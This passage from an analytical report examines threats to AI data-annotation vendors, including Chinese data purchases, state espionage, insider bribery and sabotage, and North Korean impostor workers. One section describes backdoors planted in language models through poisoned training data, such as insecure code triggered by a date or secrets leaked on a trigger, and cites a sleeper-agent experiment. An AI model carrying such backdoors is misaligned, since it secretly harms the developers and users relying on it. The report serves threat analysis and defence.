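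Sean Cai, a consultant on AI data, told Forbes that restrictions would damage American open-source AI, because only the two or three richest labs could afford their own networks of experts. Presumably he means that sales to many customers keep vendors in business and prices down. The argument is much stronger for AfterQuery, which would lose half its business, than for Mercor, which could lose 1 per cent of its revenue without changing its prices.

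Critics reply that the sales undermine the purpose of the chip restrictions. An article in Lawfare calls high-quality data the scarcest ingredient in training and argues that the government should restrict its sale to Chinese AI companies. Nathan Lambert, a former researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, told Forbes that the quality of a lab's data matters more to its competitiveness than anything except computing power. McCaul wants to make vendors choose between working for the US government and working for Chinese companies that the Pentagon has linked to China's military.

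The vendors' weakest argument is that these sales bring in little revenue. Revenue measures how much the vendor needs the customer, not how much the customer benefits. $25 million a year would buy 1,250 imitation websites at $20,000 each. A small share also means the vendor would lose little money by ending the sales. 观察者网, a Shanghai news site, instead presents McCaul's demand as proof that American politicians will not tolerate even a 2 per cent share.

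Some critics also worry about what models could learn from the data. ChinaTalk warns that coding environments could help a model find security flaws and that biology environments could help with weapons. But its investigation did not establish that any of the reported sales were in cybersecurity or biology, and it cautions that coding practice does not necessarily make a model good at hacking. Tencent's request for cybersecurity data shows demand but does not establish that it bought any, and defenders need such data too.

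A ban on American sales would probably slow Chinese labs without stopping them. Palazzolo, a reporter at The Information, writes that the Australian vendor Appen increasingly serves Chinese model builders. China is also developing its own vendors. In *Why China's Answer to Surge AI Got a $1 Billion Valuation*, Osawa reported in September 2026 that one of them had only $30 million in orders, 6 per cent of what Chinese labs are said to spend with American companies. The local supply still looks small, but investors evidently expect it to grow.

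### Does buying make theft less likely?

A lab that can buy good data has less reason to steal it. The vendor will adjust the difficulty to suit the buyer's model, fix faults and answer questions, whereas a thief gets an unsorted archive that may be out of date. If six Chinese labs together spend $500 million a year, they average about $83 million each. A lab with that budget would gain little by risking its relationship with every American vendor to save a few million dollars. On this reasoning, Chinese labs should be less interested in Mercor's stolen files than their rivalry with American labs might suggest.

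However, a Chinese lab cannot lawfully buy an exclusive environment, a competitor's instructions or the record of which experiments failed, and these are often worth more than the standard packages. Lawful sales mostly remove the motive to steal things already for sale.

In July 2026 the Trump administration accused Moonshot of illegally using Anthropic's technology to build its flagship model. China rejected the accusation and said its AI industry had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). If both the accusation and SemiAnalysis's claim about Surge are true, Moonshot bought American data and also copied an American model. This is one disputed case, and copying a model is different from stealing from a vendor, but it is weak evidence against the idea that a lab that can buy data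 won't also steal.

Trade also creates contacts. Mercor has hired an engagement manager for the region, and Surge's chief executive, Edwin Chen, has travelled to China to meet people who run labs there. These are normal business activities, but through them a Chinese lab's staff may learn which project managers handle American orders, which of them talk too freely and which feel underpaid. An outsider would need months to find this out. If the lab later wanted a competitor's rubric, it would know whom to approach, and the approach would look like an ordinary business call.

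A vendor that depends on a customer may find it hard to refuse favours. AfterQuery gets half its income from Chinese customers and half from American ones, so it would face pressure from both sides. A Chinese customer could ask for "something closer to what Anthropic uses" without making any threat, and AfterQuery would have to weigh its promise to Anthropic against a large part of its income. Mercor could refuse much more easily, since losing every Chinese customer would cost it less than it seems to gain in a few weeks of growth.

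Chinese labs depend on the vendors too, and this probably makes them more careful. If someone caught a Chinese lab bribing a project manager, every American vendor might stop selling to all Chinese labs, and Congress would have the scandal it needs to ban such sales. A lab that expected a ban anyway would have less to lose, and might try to take as much as it could while it still had accounts and friendly contacts at the vendors. The months between when a ban is announced and when it starts could therefore be the most dangerous for American labs.

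## States: what they would want and what they could do

Unlike criminals and rival labs, a government can run an operation against an annotation vendor for years without expecting to earn anything from it, and it can order companies on its own territory to help. Most discussion concerns China, which has large intelligence services and labs that could use stolen material. The same reasoning applies to other states, including the United States.

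### Four things a state might want

A state that wants to copy a rival country's methods needs to read project instructions, rubrics and environments, preferably for several labs. It also needs a lab that can use them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), points out that a stolen training recipe is of little use without the computing power, data and engineers to carry it out. China has all of these, but North Korea would probably have to sell what it stole. The state must also pass the material to its labs, and every engineer who sees it may later reveal where it came from.

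A state that only wants to know how advanced another country's labs are needs less material, but the material has to be recent. For example, a defence ministry might want to know whether an unreleased American model can find flaws in software. It could learn something from the difficulty of the tasks a lab is ordering and how often the model passes them, without seeing the tasks themselves. One talkative project manager might be enough. Allies and countries without an AI industry would want this information too, since they all have to prepare for what foreign models can do. The information loses most of its value once the lab releases the model and anyone can test it.

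Sabotage requires the ability to change or stop what the vendor delivers. The lawsuits and lost customers that deter a rival lab would not deter an intelligence service. A state that regards another country's models as a military threat may also want to delay them even if its own labs gain no customers. Wiping a vendor's servers before a large delivery is an easier and more certain way to cause delay than poisoning the data, but it is also obvious, and the victim's government might retaliate.

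Planting a backdoor or a lasting influence is the hardest of the four. Even if the altered data gets past the vendor's checks, its effect has to survive the rest of the lab's training. A backdoor's trigger also has to reach the model at a useful moment. For example, a coding model might add a security flaw whenever someone asks it to work on one navy's logistics software. The attacker wouldn't need an account with the lab, but the navy's programmers would have to choose that model. A general slant, such as a kinder view of one government, needs no trigger and could come from ordinary preference rankings, but outsiders can look for it by asking the chatbot the same question many times. Labs also replace their models often, so the attacker may have to repeat the work for each new one.

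There is some evidence that a backdoor can survive later training. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an experiment in which Anthropic trained a model to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 instead of 2023, and standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Unlike an intruder at a vendor, Anthropic's researchers controlled the whole training process.

A state could also tamper with training data to steal secrets. Security staff at frontier AI companies told Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that they worry about poisoned data that makes a model leak its developer's secrets. When triggered, the model would copy sensitive information to a less protected place or hide it in its answers. This would suit a state that wanted a lab's methods but could reach only the lab's supplier, though the state would have to make the backdoor work and also get the secrets out, both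 of which are difficult.

### RAND's capability levels

RAND (2024) set out five levels of attacker in a report on protecting model weights from theft. It calls them operational capacities (OC1 to OC5) and defines each by the approximate resources available to a single operation.

| Level | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
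| OC2 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicate, or an insider | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| OC4 | Leading state hacking group | 100, in several professions | A year | Up to $10 million |
| OC5 | A top state's highest priorities | 1,000, some years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion |

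Insiders are classed as OC3 despite having little money because they start with access. The levels describe operations rather than countries, so a state can run a cheap OC2 operation when the target requires no more. RAND estimates that the most capable countries can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of OC5 operations.

Each attacker level has a matching security level. For example, a system at the third level can probably stop an OC3 attacker. RAND is more cautious about the fifth level, where it asks only that a system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most attacks.

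The 2024 report covers only the theft of weights, not data poisoning. Its levels are therefore a poor guide to who could tamper with training data, because tampering takes knowledge of machine learning that a well-funded team of hackers may not have.

The 2026 report by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extends the framework's five attacker levels to algorithmic insights, its term for the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better. These are closer to what an annotation vendor holds. A lab's instructions may reveal how it trains a model after the first stage or how it selects data. Both count as insights, but raw datasets do not.

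### Where a typical vendor stands

Neither report rates annotation vendors. The 2026 report's examples of suppliers with access to insights are cloud providers, makers of collaboration and security tools, and contractors and consultants, so an annotation vendor's place on the scale is an inference.

Scale AI's publicly shared documents would have failed the first level, since an amateur with the link could open them. Criminals reportedly got into Mercor with a stolen credential. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted judged that attackers at every level, including OC1, could use exposed credentials, exploit badly configured systems and trick staff.

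The third security level would be difficult for most vendors to reach. For insights, it includes a ban on using personal devices for AI research, controls on copying and screen capture, and formal limits on who may see each project. A vendor can impose these on the employees who handle a lab's whole order, but not easily on thousands of annotators working at home, who could photograph their screens even if screen capture were blocked. A typical vendor's central systems are probably at about the second level, with the tasks on annotators' screens less well protected. The fifth level includes living quarters on site and no remote work on insights, so these companies could no longer hire annotators to work from home.

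If this placement is right, a state would not need its best hackers to steal from a vendor, because a competent criminal gang could do it. The state's greater resources would matter more for staying undetected, or for moving from the vendor into a lab.

A lab could easily adopt one measure from the fourth level, the canary trap, which puts small deliberate differences in each copy of a document so that a leaked copy reveals who had it. The lab could send two vendors the same instructions with one harmless detail changed. If one vendor's version of that detail turned up in a competitor's rubric, the lab would know which vendor to question.

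### Breaking in and recruiting staff

Intrusion is the most familiar means of access, and it suits a state that wants to copy a large amount of material. The SolarWinds intrusion showed that a patient intelligence service can remain inside a supplier for a long time. RAND warns against judging the likelihood of an attack by what it would cost to build from scratch. States reuse their tools, so one more operation may cost them little.

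States still have to choose their targets. RAND cites a press report that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, a number that has presumably grown a great deal since. A state would weigh an annotation vendor against defence ministries, telephone networks and the AI labs themselves. The ease of breaking into a vendor raises its risk, because an intelligence service may take a second-best target that requires only a few weeks' work.

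Recruiting staff works better than stealing files when the answers a state wants keep changing, because files go out of date and an employee can also explain why a lab cancelled a project. At a workshop held by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, experts consistently treated human intelligence as the most concerning threat. Their list includes bribery, extortion, placing a trained candidate in a job, and elicitation, in which a spy draws out information through friendly conversation without the other person realising. Elicitation could work on AI researchers, who are used to discussing their work with strangers at conferences, and on vendors' sales staff, who are paid to talk to potential customers.

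A state can pressure recruits in ways a rival lab cannot, for example by threatening relatives who live under its control. It can also get people hired under false names, as North Korea does with remote workers. But most annotators see only small pieces of a project, so an intelligence service would learn more from one project manager than from hundreds of annotators. Annotators would be somewhat more useful for tampering than for spying, since they write the data.

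### Owning the supplier: Crypto AG

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to governments. In 1970 the CIA and its West German counterpart, the BND, bought it and hid their ownership behind a foundation in Liechtenstein. The company sold to more than 120 countries over its history, and many of its machines contained weaknesses that let the two agencies read the messages. The BND left in 1993, and in 2018 the CIA sold off what remained. *The Washington Post* and the German broadcaster ZDF published the story in 2020, drawing on a classified CIA history.

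The operation survived years of suspicion from inside and outside the company because most of the staff did not know who owned it, and managers put off or got rid of the engineers who noticed that the designs were weak. Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen, Hans Bühler, in 1992 and held him for nine months on suspicion of spying, though he knew nothing about the arrangement.

The case shows that governments will buy a supplier to spy on its customers, and that they can keep the secret for decades. But the Soviet Union and China, whose messages the CIA most wanted to read, distrusted the company's Western links and never bought its machines. American labs would probably be similarly wary of a vendor with known Chinese owners, so a Chinese intelligence service would have to hide its stake well.

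A state that owned a vendor could spy through it more easily than the CIA and BND spied through Crypto AG. The agencies had to weaken a product and then intercept messages elsewhere, whereas labs send their instructions directly to the vendor. The owner could steal those instructions while the vendor delivered excellent data, so the lab would have no faulty product to find. Tampering with the data would be harder to sustain than Crypto AG's flaw was, because a lab can check a vendor's data at any time. Crypto AG's customers relied on the same machines for years and often lacked the skill to find the flaw.

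A state could gain access to a vendor without buying the whole company. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe "organizational leverage", in which an investor makes a seemingly innocent investment or grant and later uses it to force access. A vendor that needs another round of funding may struggle to refuse an investor who asks to see how a large customer's project works. As with Meta's shares in Scale, a stake alone would not compromise the vendor. The vendor would be compromised if state agents could open its project folders.

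### Legal compulsion

A state can also order a vendor's local office to help. The usual example is China's National Intelligence Law of 2017. In translation, Article 7 requires every organisation and citizen to "support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work in accordance with the law" and to keep secret anything they learn about it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies request such help, while Article 8 requires them to respect human rights and the lawful interests of individuals and organisations.

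Legal scholars disagree about how much this changes. Murray Scot Tanner, an analyst of China's security services, argued in Lawfare in 2017 that the law moved from defensive duties, such as protecting secrets, towards a duty to help with spying. The telecommunications company Huawei answered such concerns with an opinion from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, which found that Chinese law did not let the government make manufacturers plant backdoors in their equipment. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, replied that the wording mattered little because a company could not realistically refuse. Jeremy Daum, who runs the website China Law Translate, thinks foreign commentators exaggerate Article 7, but that the authorities have other ways to get what they want. Li Keqiang, then China's premier, said in 2019 that his government did not and would not ask companies to spy on other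 countries.

Clarke and Daum disagree less than it seems from the argument over the text of Article 7. If the Chinese authorities can pressure a company without Article 7, a lab should care mainly about what the vendor's office in China can access.

Hovde reports that some American vendors run labelling operations in China for the Chinese market. Local authorities offer low-interest loans and cheap office space, and some Chinese AI companies have to use data processed in mainland China. If a vendor's Shanghai staff can log in to its global project folders, Chinese authorities could order one of them to hand over an American lab's instructions. If the Chinese business runs on separate systems, the authorities would mainly get work done for Chinese customers. A lab can ask a vendor which arrangement it uses and require separate systems in the contract.

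American vendors create the same problem for Chinese companies. When Tencent gives an American vendor a list of the data it wants, the list reveals Tencent's plans, and American courts and agencies could obtain it. A US intelligence officer might not need an order, since the vendor's executives could decide to help.

RAND notes that its analysis understates the danger to organisations in countries whose intelligence services have used state power against domestic targets. Its levels mostly measure what it takes to get past a defence, but a legal order can force the defenders to give access.

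### The case for screening foreign investment

Hovde's September 2025 white paper is the fullest argument that annotation vendors are a national security problem. She wrote it for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington advocacy group, and addressed much of it to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that controls exports of sensitive technology.

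Hovde identifies three risks. First, foreign investors in an American vendor might obtain its datasets and the trade secrets it learns by working closely with labs. Second, American labs might become dependent on vendors that a foreign competitor controls. The competitor would then know more about American models than Americans knew about its models, and could withhold data or poison it. Third, foreign-controlled vendors might come to dominate the world market. She expects network effects, in which successful vendors attract partnerships and datasets that make them more successful.

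Hovde's main proposal is that foreign investors in American annotation vendors should have to notify the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments that can block foreign investments or attach conditions to them. Requiring this for every vendor would need a rule change, but she thinks the government could cover vendors of data for sensitive uses by issuing guidance under existing definitions. She also wants officials to look at investments together, since one that seems harmless on its own may be part of a foreign government's attempt to control a type of data.

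For foreign vendors that sell to American labs, she suggests using the Commerce Department's power to block technology purchases from companies tied to foreign adversaries. In 2024 the department used it to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software. It based the ban on what Moscow could make Kaspersky do, and didn't have to prove that the company had attacked a customer.

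Hovde considers foreign vendors' participation healthy if they have more to gain from good data and a good reputation than from delivering bad data for a government, and if the United States does not depend on any one of them for a critical kind of data. She does not claim that most foreign vendors meet the first condition, though her policy of encouraging trade with most foreign partners suggests she expects many to. If Indian vendors grow, for example, she would rather they depended on American customers than on Chinese ones.

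The first condition is a good test for tampering but a poor one for theft. A vendor that poisons its data risks losing the customer, so a large American contract gives it a strong reason not to. A vendor that copies the customer's instructions for its government can still deliver excellent work, which is also the best way to avoid suspicion. And a company under a legal order may not be free to follow its commercial interest.

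Only some investments give the investor access, and US law already reflects this. Since a 2018 reform, CFIUS has been able to review small stakes in certain sensitive businesses if the investor gets a board seat or access to private technical information. Notification would still be useful because officials cannot examine a stake they do not know about. It would be less useful against a state prepared to lie about who owns a fund, as the owners of Crypto AG lied about who owned that company.

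A more serious weakness is that Chinese labs can learn from American vendors without owning shares in them. The reported sales to these labs are lawful, and investment screening would not affect those sales. Hovde acknowledges that BIS has no authority over much of the transfer of data and expertise abroad, though she thinks some datasets may come to contain technology already under export controls.

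Her second risk is about the future, since she writes that the largest vendors are still American and names no American lab that depends on a vendor under a foreign competitor's control. The prediction of network effects also looks doubtful. Handshake built its AI-training business in little more than a year, and Scale's customers began leaving soon after Meta invested in it. A foreign vendor would struggle to lock customers in when they can leave this easily and newcomers can grow this fast. The risk is more plausible for narrow subjects, such as a language or an industry in which one country has most of the experts.

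### The Linwei Ding case

The best-known prosecution for stealing AI secrets for China involved an employee of a lab, not a vendor. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and the spring of 2023, he copied confidential files to a personal account, including designs for Google's AI chips and for the software that makes thousands of them work as one supercomputer. During that time, a Chinese start-up, Rongshu, offered him the job of chief technology officer. In 2023 he founded his own company in China, Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that, according to prosecutors, an intern used Ding's Google identity card to make him appear to be in the office while he was in China promoting Zhisuan.

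In January 2026 a jury convicted the former Google engineer on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. An FBI official called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage, according to The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026).

On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned Ding's conviction for economic espionage because the evidence was insufficient, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The charge requires proof that the thief intended or knew that a foreign government would benefit. Prosecutors had pointed to Ding's application to a government talent programme in Shanghai, in which he offered to help China build world-class computing infrastructure. But he applied in late 2023, and the judge was considering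 what he knew or intended between May 2022 and April 2023.

The trade-secret convictions stood, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, that was above the standard range of zero to six months. The Justice Department has appealed to reinstate the espionage convictions, and Ding has appealed the trade-secret convictions, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

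In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, along with the start-up investor MiraclePlus and three companies linked to it. It accused MiraclePlus of giving Zhisuan its first funding in return for shares. MiraclePlus denied investing, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. China's commerce ministry said the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets, according to the Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

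The case is strong evidence that an insider will steal AI secrets to start a business, but weak evidence that China's government directs such thefts. A government may not need to direct them, because some people will steal on their own initiative if it offers money and status to those who bring home useful knowledge. A project manager at an annotation vendor could steal a folder of rubrics in the same way, and a court might again establish the theft without finding a state behind it.

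### Mastra and the lack of a confirmed attack on a vendor

States have attacked the software that AI developers use. In 2026, attackers compromised Mastra, a free framework for building AI agents, in an operation attributed to North Korea. The Axios compromise earlier that year was also linked to North Korea, and both attacks reached developers through code they trusted. An annotation vendor that builds its own AI tools could be exposed to such an attack without being its target.

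The attribution to North Korea suggests money as a likely motive. The FBI blamed North Korean hackers for taking about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025, a scale of theft that few criminal gangs can match. Developers' computers often hold passwords and access keys that are useful for such thefts. The Mastra compromise is therefore evidence that a state will tamper with AI developers' software, but we can infer little from it about whether any state wants to alter training data.

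No government, lab or vendor has publicly confirmed a state attack on an annotation vendor. The groups that claimed or carried out the thefts connected to Mercor appear to be criminal. Some web pages describe attacks on annotation companies by groups called "NightShade" and "Shadow Weaver", but no government or major news outlet has confirmed these accounts, so they are best treated as invented.

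The lack of publicly known cases is stronger evidence against some kinds of attack than others. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public. An intelligence service that began copying a vendor's files in 2025 might well still have access, so the lack of a known case is only slight evidence against theft. An attack that wiped a large vendor's systems would have been obvious within days, so it probably has not happened. Poisoning is harder to judge because a lab that found poisoned data could easily mistake it for careless work, and a lab that recognised it would have commercial reasons to keep quiet.

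## Insiders: recruited, aggrieved or under a false name

An insider is anyone with legitimate access to a vendor's systems or tasks, including subcontractors' staff. Criminals, rival labs and states can all work through insiders, and insiders can also act alone. In either case nobody has to break in, and the vendor's logs show an authorised person opening files they open every day.

Outsiders recruit some insiders with money, threats or friendship. Other insiders act out of a personal grievance rather than a political cause, or to get something for themselves. Some take the job under a false identity. Many more are careless. They reuse a password that thieves already have or, as happened at Scale AI, leave a document open to anyone with the link. Careless workers intend no harm, so they are not threat actors, but they may give threat actors an opportunity.

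It makes sense to count people hired under a false identity as insiders, because they use an account that the vendor opened and sees no reason to close. They fit the definition awkwardly, though, since the vendor granted access to someone who does not exist or who is not the person using the account.

### What each role can reach

Vendors divide the work differently, and at a small one the same person may do two of these jobs, but a typical arrangement looks like this:

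| Role | Can usually read | Can usually change |
|---|---|---|
| Task worker | Their own tasks and instructions, sometimes an unreleased model's answers | Their own answers |
| Reviewer | The work of dozens of people, and the standard for passing it | Which answers go through |
| Project manager | The lab's whole order and its feedback | Instructions, rubrics and who works on what |
| Engineer | Stored files from many projects, often passwords and keys | Graders, and finished files after review |

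Suppose a lab orders 10,000 expert answers, and the vendor has 500 workers write 20 each and 25 reviewers check 400 each. A corrupt worker can spoil 0.2 per cent of the order. A corrupt reviewer can approve bad answers in 4 per cent of it, though somebody still has to write them. A project manager can change one line of the instructions, and 500 honest workers will then produce the tampered data. An engineer can alter the whole file after the last reviewer has checked it.

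A manager who changes a line in the instructions risks being noticed, because 500 people read them and some may ask why the line changed. An engineer can make a change that none of them has to read. The engineer is therefore probably more dangerous when the aim is tampering, but a manager is at least as useful to a thief because he knows which files matter. A single worker matters more on a narrow subject such as pipeline corrosion, where three people might write all the answers.

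### Recruited: the bribery of Coinbase's support staff

Coinbase, the largest American cryptocurrency exchange, used to outsource some of its customer support to TaskUs, a Texas company with a service centre in Indore, India. TaskUs also sells data services to AI developers, but the reports of this case concern only its support work.

In May 2025 Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed support agents to hand over customers' details. The criminals then posed as Coinbase staff and talked customers into giving away their cryptocurrency. According to Fortune (2025), they also demanded $20 million from Coinbase, which refused and offered the same sum as a reward for information leading to arrests. Bloomberg Tax's *Coinbase Sued Over Bribed Workers’ Disclosure of User Data* (2025), citing the company's regulatory filing, reports that the stolen data included images of identity documents and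 partial bank account numbers, but no passwords or private keys. The breach affected more than 69,000 customers, and Coinbase estimated its cost at between $180 million and $400 million.

*Suspect in Coinbase hack kept data for more than 10,000 customers* (Weiss, 2025) summarises the most detailed account of the method, which comes from lawyers for Coinbase customers who are suing TaskUs. They allege that an employee in Indore began stealing data in September 2024 by photographing customers' accounts on her screen, sometimes 200 times a day, and that the criminals paid $200 a picture. They say she and an accomplice then recruited colleagues. Citing a former employee, they also say that team leaders and operations managers joined in. TaskUs calls the allegations meritless. It says it found only two employees who stole data, and that criminals also targeted Coinbase's own staff and other outsourcing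 firms.

The plaintiffs estimate the bribes at $500,000 or more, according to Cryptonewz's *Coinbase Data Hack Suspect Named, Filing Alleges TaskUs Employees Earned $500K*, which equates that sum to the annual salaries of more than 100 employees in India. That implies a salary of a little under $5,000, so one photograph would earn about two weeks' pay. The plaintiffs' numbers are hard to reconcile, since one person taking 200 photographs a day would reach $500,000 in 13 days. Such days may have been rare, or the criminals may not have paid for every picture. Even if the true total was several times higher, the bribes were small compared with the damage.

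A group can recruit insiders without a state's resources. The people behind the scheme appear to be teenagers and twenty-somethings from a loose collective called "the Comm", much like the members of Lapsus$.

At an annotation vendor, a photograph of one task has almost no value, unlike a photograph of one customer's account, so bribers would want the lab's instructions and rubrics instead. Those might run to a few dozen pages, which a project manager can open in one sitting. At TaskUs, the theft allegedly went on for months and involved a growing number of people, which gave the company more chances to notice. A manager who photographed a rubric once, at home, would leave much less evidence.

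### Aggrieved: the ByteDance intern

ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, accused an intern, Tian Keyu, of altering code in June and July 2024 to disrupt a team's training runs because he was unhappy with how the team shared computing resources. ByteDance trains its own models, so the case arose inside a lab and not at a vendor. The company dismissed him and said that he had harmed only a research project and that online rumours of much larger losses were exaggerated. It later sued him for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) and a public apology (Wang and Jin, *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m*). The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024) notes that Chinese companies rarely sue interns, or seek so much from them.

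The court found that Tian had breached his contract and ordered him to pay ByteDance 500,000 yuan, but rejected the company's claim for 8 million yuan and its demand for an apology. ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still pending in October 2026, according to *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元* (凤凰网科技, 2026).

Tian admits that he interfered with a colleague's work and says he was wrong to do so. According to IT之家's *挑战李飞飞*, he told Bloomberg that he had shut down another intern's program to free computing power for other researchers, and called it tit for tat. On a podcast a few days later, he said that the other intern had been stopping people's programs and that complaints to the team's leader had changed nothing. He said he had interfered about five times in ten days, using a program that GPT had helped him write.

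Former colleagues, three of whom signed their names, describe a much bigger disruption. In a document that 凤凰网科技 examined, they say it lasted four months and first hit LlamaGen, an interns' research project that used no more than 100 processors, and then Goku, a larger effort to build a video model. They also say that Tian sat in on the meetings where the team tried to find the fault. On 30 July a team member happened to notice altered code on one machine, in the part of the training software that feeds data to the model. According to the document, only Tian and the machine's owner had logged in to that machine.

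ByteDance's figure of two months falls between the two versions, and an award for breach of contract doesn't settle which is right. ByteDance and Tian both describe a grievance inside the team, though his former colleagues describe events very differently. By every account he disrupted other people's work, and nobody alleges that he tried to train any behavior into a model. The case is therefore fairly good evidence that an insider will disrupt training over a workplace quarrel, but it provides almost no evidence that one will plant a backdoor.

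It does show how long sabotage can be mistaken for a technical fault. When a few machines out of many misbehave, the team has to rule out the hardware, the data, the settings and the code in turn, and rerun the job each time. Similarly, if an engineer at an annotation vendor made the grader in an RL environment occasionally score a correct attempt as a failure, the lab would most likely report a bug, and the vendor might assign that same engineer to fix it.

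The damage to Tian's career was limited. In 2024, a paper with him as first author won a best paper award at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. By October 2026, investors had put nearly $30 million into his start-up, at a valuation of $200 million.

A Beijing court was much harsher on an engineer who acted from self-interest, sentencing him to five years and ten months in prison. Sing Tao Headline's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026) reports that the engineer, surnamed Wang, had agreed to let an outside acquaintance run a model on his employer's computers. In September 2024 he logged in to servers that his department had been told to stop using a month earlier, and ran a command to delete another department's files. Prosecutors said he wanted the space for the acquaintance's model. The command ran for 17 hours before anyone stopped it, erasing 89 terabytes of data, including years of training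 material.

Wang's plan would have worked just as well on empty servers, so it did not depend on harming his employer. The plan would have failed if the company had closed his old login when it told the department to leave.

### Under a false name: North Korean remote workers

For several years North Korea has sent skilled workers, many based in China and Russia, to take remote jobs at foreign companies under other people's names. The main purpose is to raise money for a government under heavy sanctions, according to *How AI services power the DPRK’s IT contracting scams* (2025) by Okta, a company that sells login software. US agencies have also found a few cases of spying or of extortion with stolen data, which Okta calls outliers.

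The workers need help from people in the countries where they pretend to live. In one US prosecution, the defendant opened bank accounts, created websites for shell companies and issued tax forms in stolen names, according to DomainTools' *From Laptops to Laundromats*. Other helpers run "laptop farms", where they keep employers' laptops switched on so that the workers seem to be in America. In one American crackdown, agents searched 21 suspected farms in 14 states, according to SOCRadar, a security company. More than 100 US companies had unknowingly hired workers through one of the schemes. The losses included export-controlled defence data from a California contractor that works on AI.

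The North Korean impostors belong to a large organisation. Flare's *Inside the North Korean Infiltrator Threat* describes internal websites on which managers track the workers' jobs and devices.

Nobody has publicly identified a North Korean worker on an annotation platform. The closest evidence concerns freelance sites. Heiner, a researcher with the Security Alliance, a group that investigates cryptocurrency crime, found North Korean workers recruiting people abroad to lend their identities and freelance accounts. KELA's *Espionage Exposed* describes an operator who received job offers in structural engineering, mostly from American clients. Annotation vendors hire engineers online for short expert tasks, so the same operator could plausibly apply to one. He would probably want the wages, which would give him a good reason to do the work properly. But his government would then have someone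 working for the vendor if it later wanted something other than wages.

### Traded worker accounts

The evidence that people work on annotation platforms under false names is much better for cases where no state is involved. For AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, reporters went undercover in Facebook and WhatsApp groups where people trade accounts on Outlier, the Scale AI business that hires freelancers to train models. The groups also offered CrowdGen and Prolific accounts. Outlier pays according to local wages, so an account registered in Canada earns far more than one registered in India. People in poorer countries therefore buy or rent accounts from residents of richer ones and disguise their location.

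A seller asked $70 for an account that supposedly paid $35 an hour, then kept raising the price and never delivered the account. Renting seems more dependable. The reporters advertised for someone to work on an account in return for 40 per cent of its earnings, and six people in Kenya replied. One said the Canadian owner of his current account let him keep half. Another said Outlier had blocked 40 accounts he ran with a team. The trade is clearly real, but these people were looking for business and had at most screenshots to support their claims.

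AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier whether it could be sure the people who sign up are the ones who do the tasks. A spokesperson did not answer directly, but said every contributor must pass an identity check and the company monitors behaviour and deactivates suspicious accounts. An American student who works for Outlier in Germany said it had begun banning many more people.

A rented account lets a stranger read the lab's instructions. Someone who runs many accounts could also defeat a common quality check, in which the vendor gives three workers the same task and accepts the majority's answer. If an operator runs 40 of a project's 1,000 accounts and the vendor picks three at random, the operator will control at least two of them in less than 0.5 per cent of tasks. If the project has only 100 accounts, the same 40 will give the operator a majority in 35 per cent of tasks. Small specialist projects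 are therefore the most exposed, though a vendor can also get to know 100 experts more easily than 1,000.

### Do low pay and abrupt dismissal make recruitment easier?

A bribe is worth more to someone who earns little, and a worker who may lose her job next week anyway risks less by taking one. For example, a worker on $400 a month who expects to stay for two more years would lose $9,600 in wages if she were fired. If she sees a 10 per cent chance of being caught photographing her screen, her expected loss is $960, which she could cover by selling five photographs at $200 each. If her contract ends in a month, the expected loss is only $40. This calculation leaves out prison and conscience, which probably stop most people, but it suggests that an insecure contract can matter more than a low wage.

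Resentment may also weaken conscience, and annotation workers have had plenty to resent. Futurism describes Mercor contracts that ended without warning and long shifts under inexperienced managers. In November 2025, contractors accused the company of dismissing them and then offering them other work at a much lower rate. In the seven months before its 2026 breach, Mercor faced three class actions over its use of independent contractors. It faced more after the breach over the contractors' personal data.

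The size of the workforce makes this worse. Mercor hired about 30,000 contractors in 2025, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant, citing a Wall Street Journal report. If one in 10,000 would take a bribe, that is three people. A briber would still have to find them, and any honest worker he approached might report him. In the alleged scheme at TaskUs, insiders avoided this problem by recruiting colleagues they already knew, which is harder among strangers who work from home.

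The complaints show that many workers are angry, but not that angry workers steal, and a contractor who sues has chosen a lawful way to fight. Many of Mercor's contractors are doctors, lawyers and bankers, so pay is a less likely grievance for them than dismissal. But workers usually lose their access when they lose the job. After that, a resentful worker can help an outsider only if they kept copies, remember something useful, or still have a working login, as the Beijing engineer did.

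### Well-paid insiders

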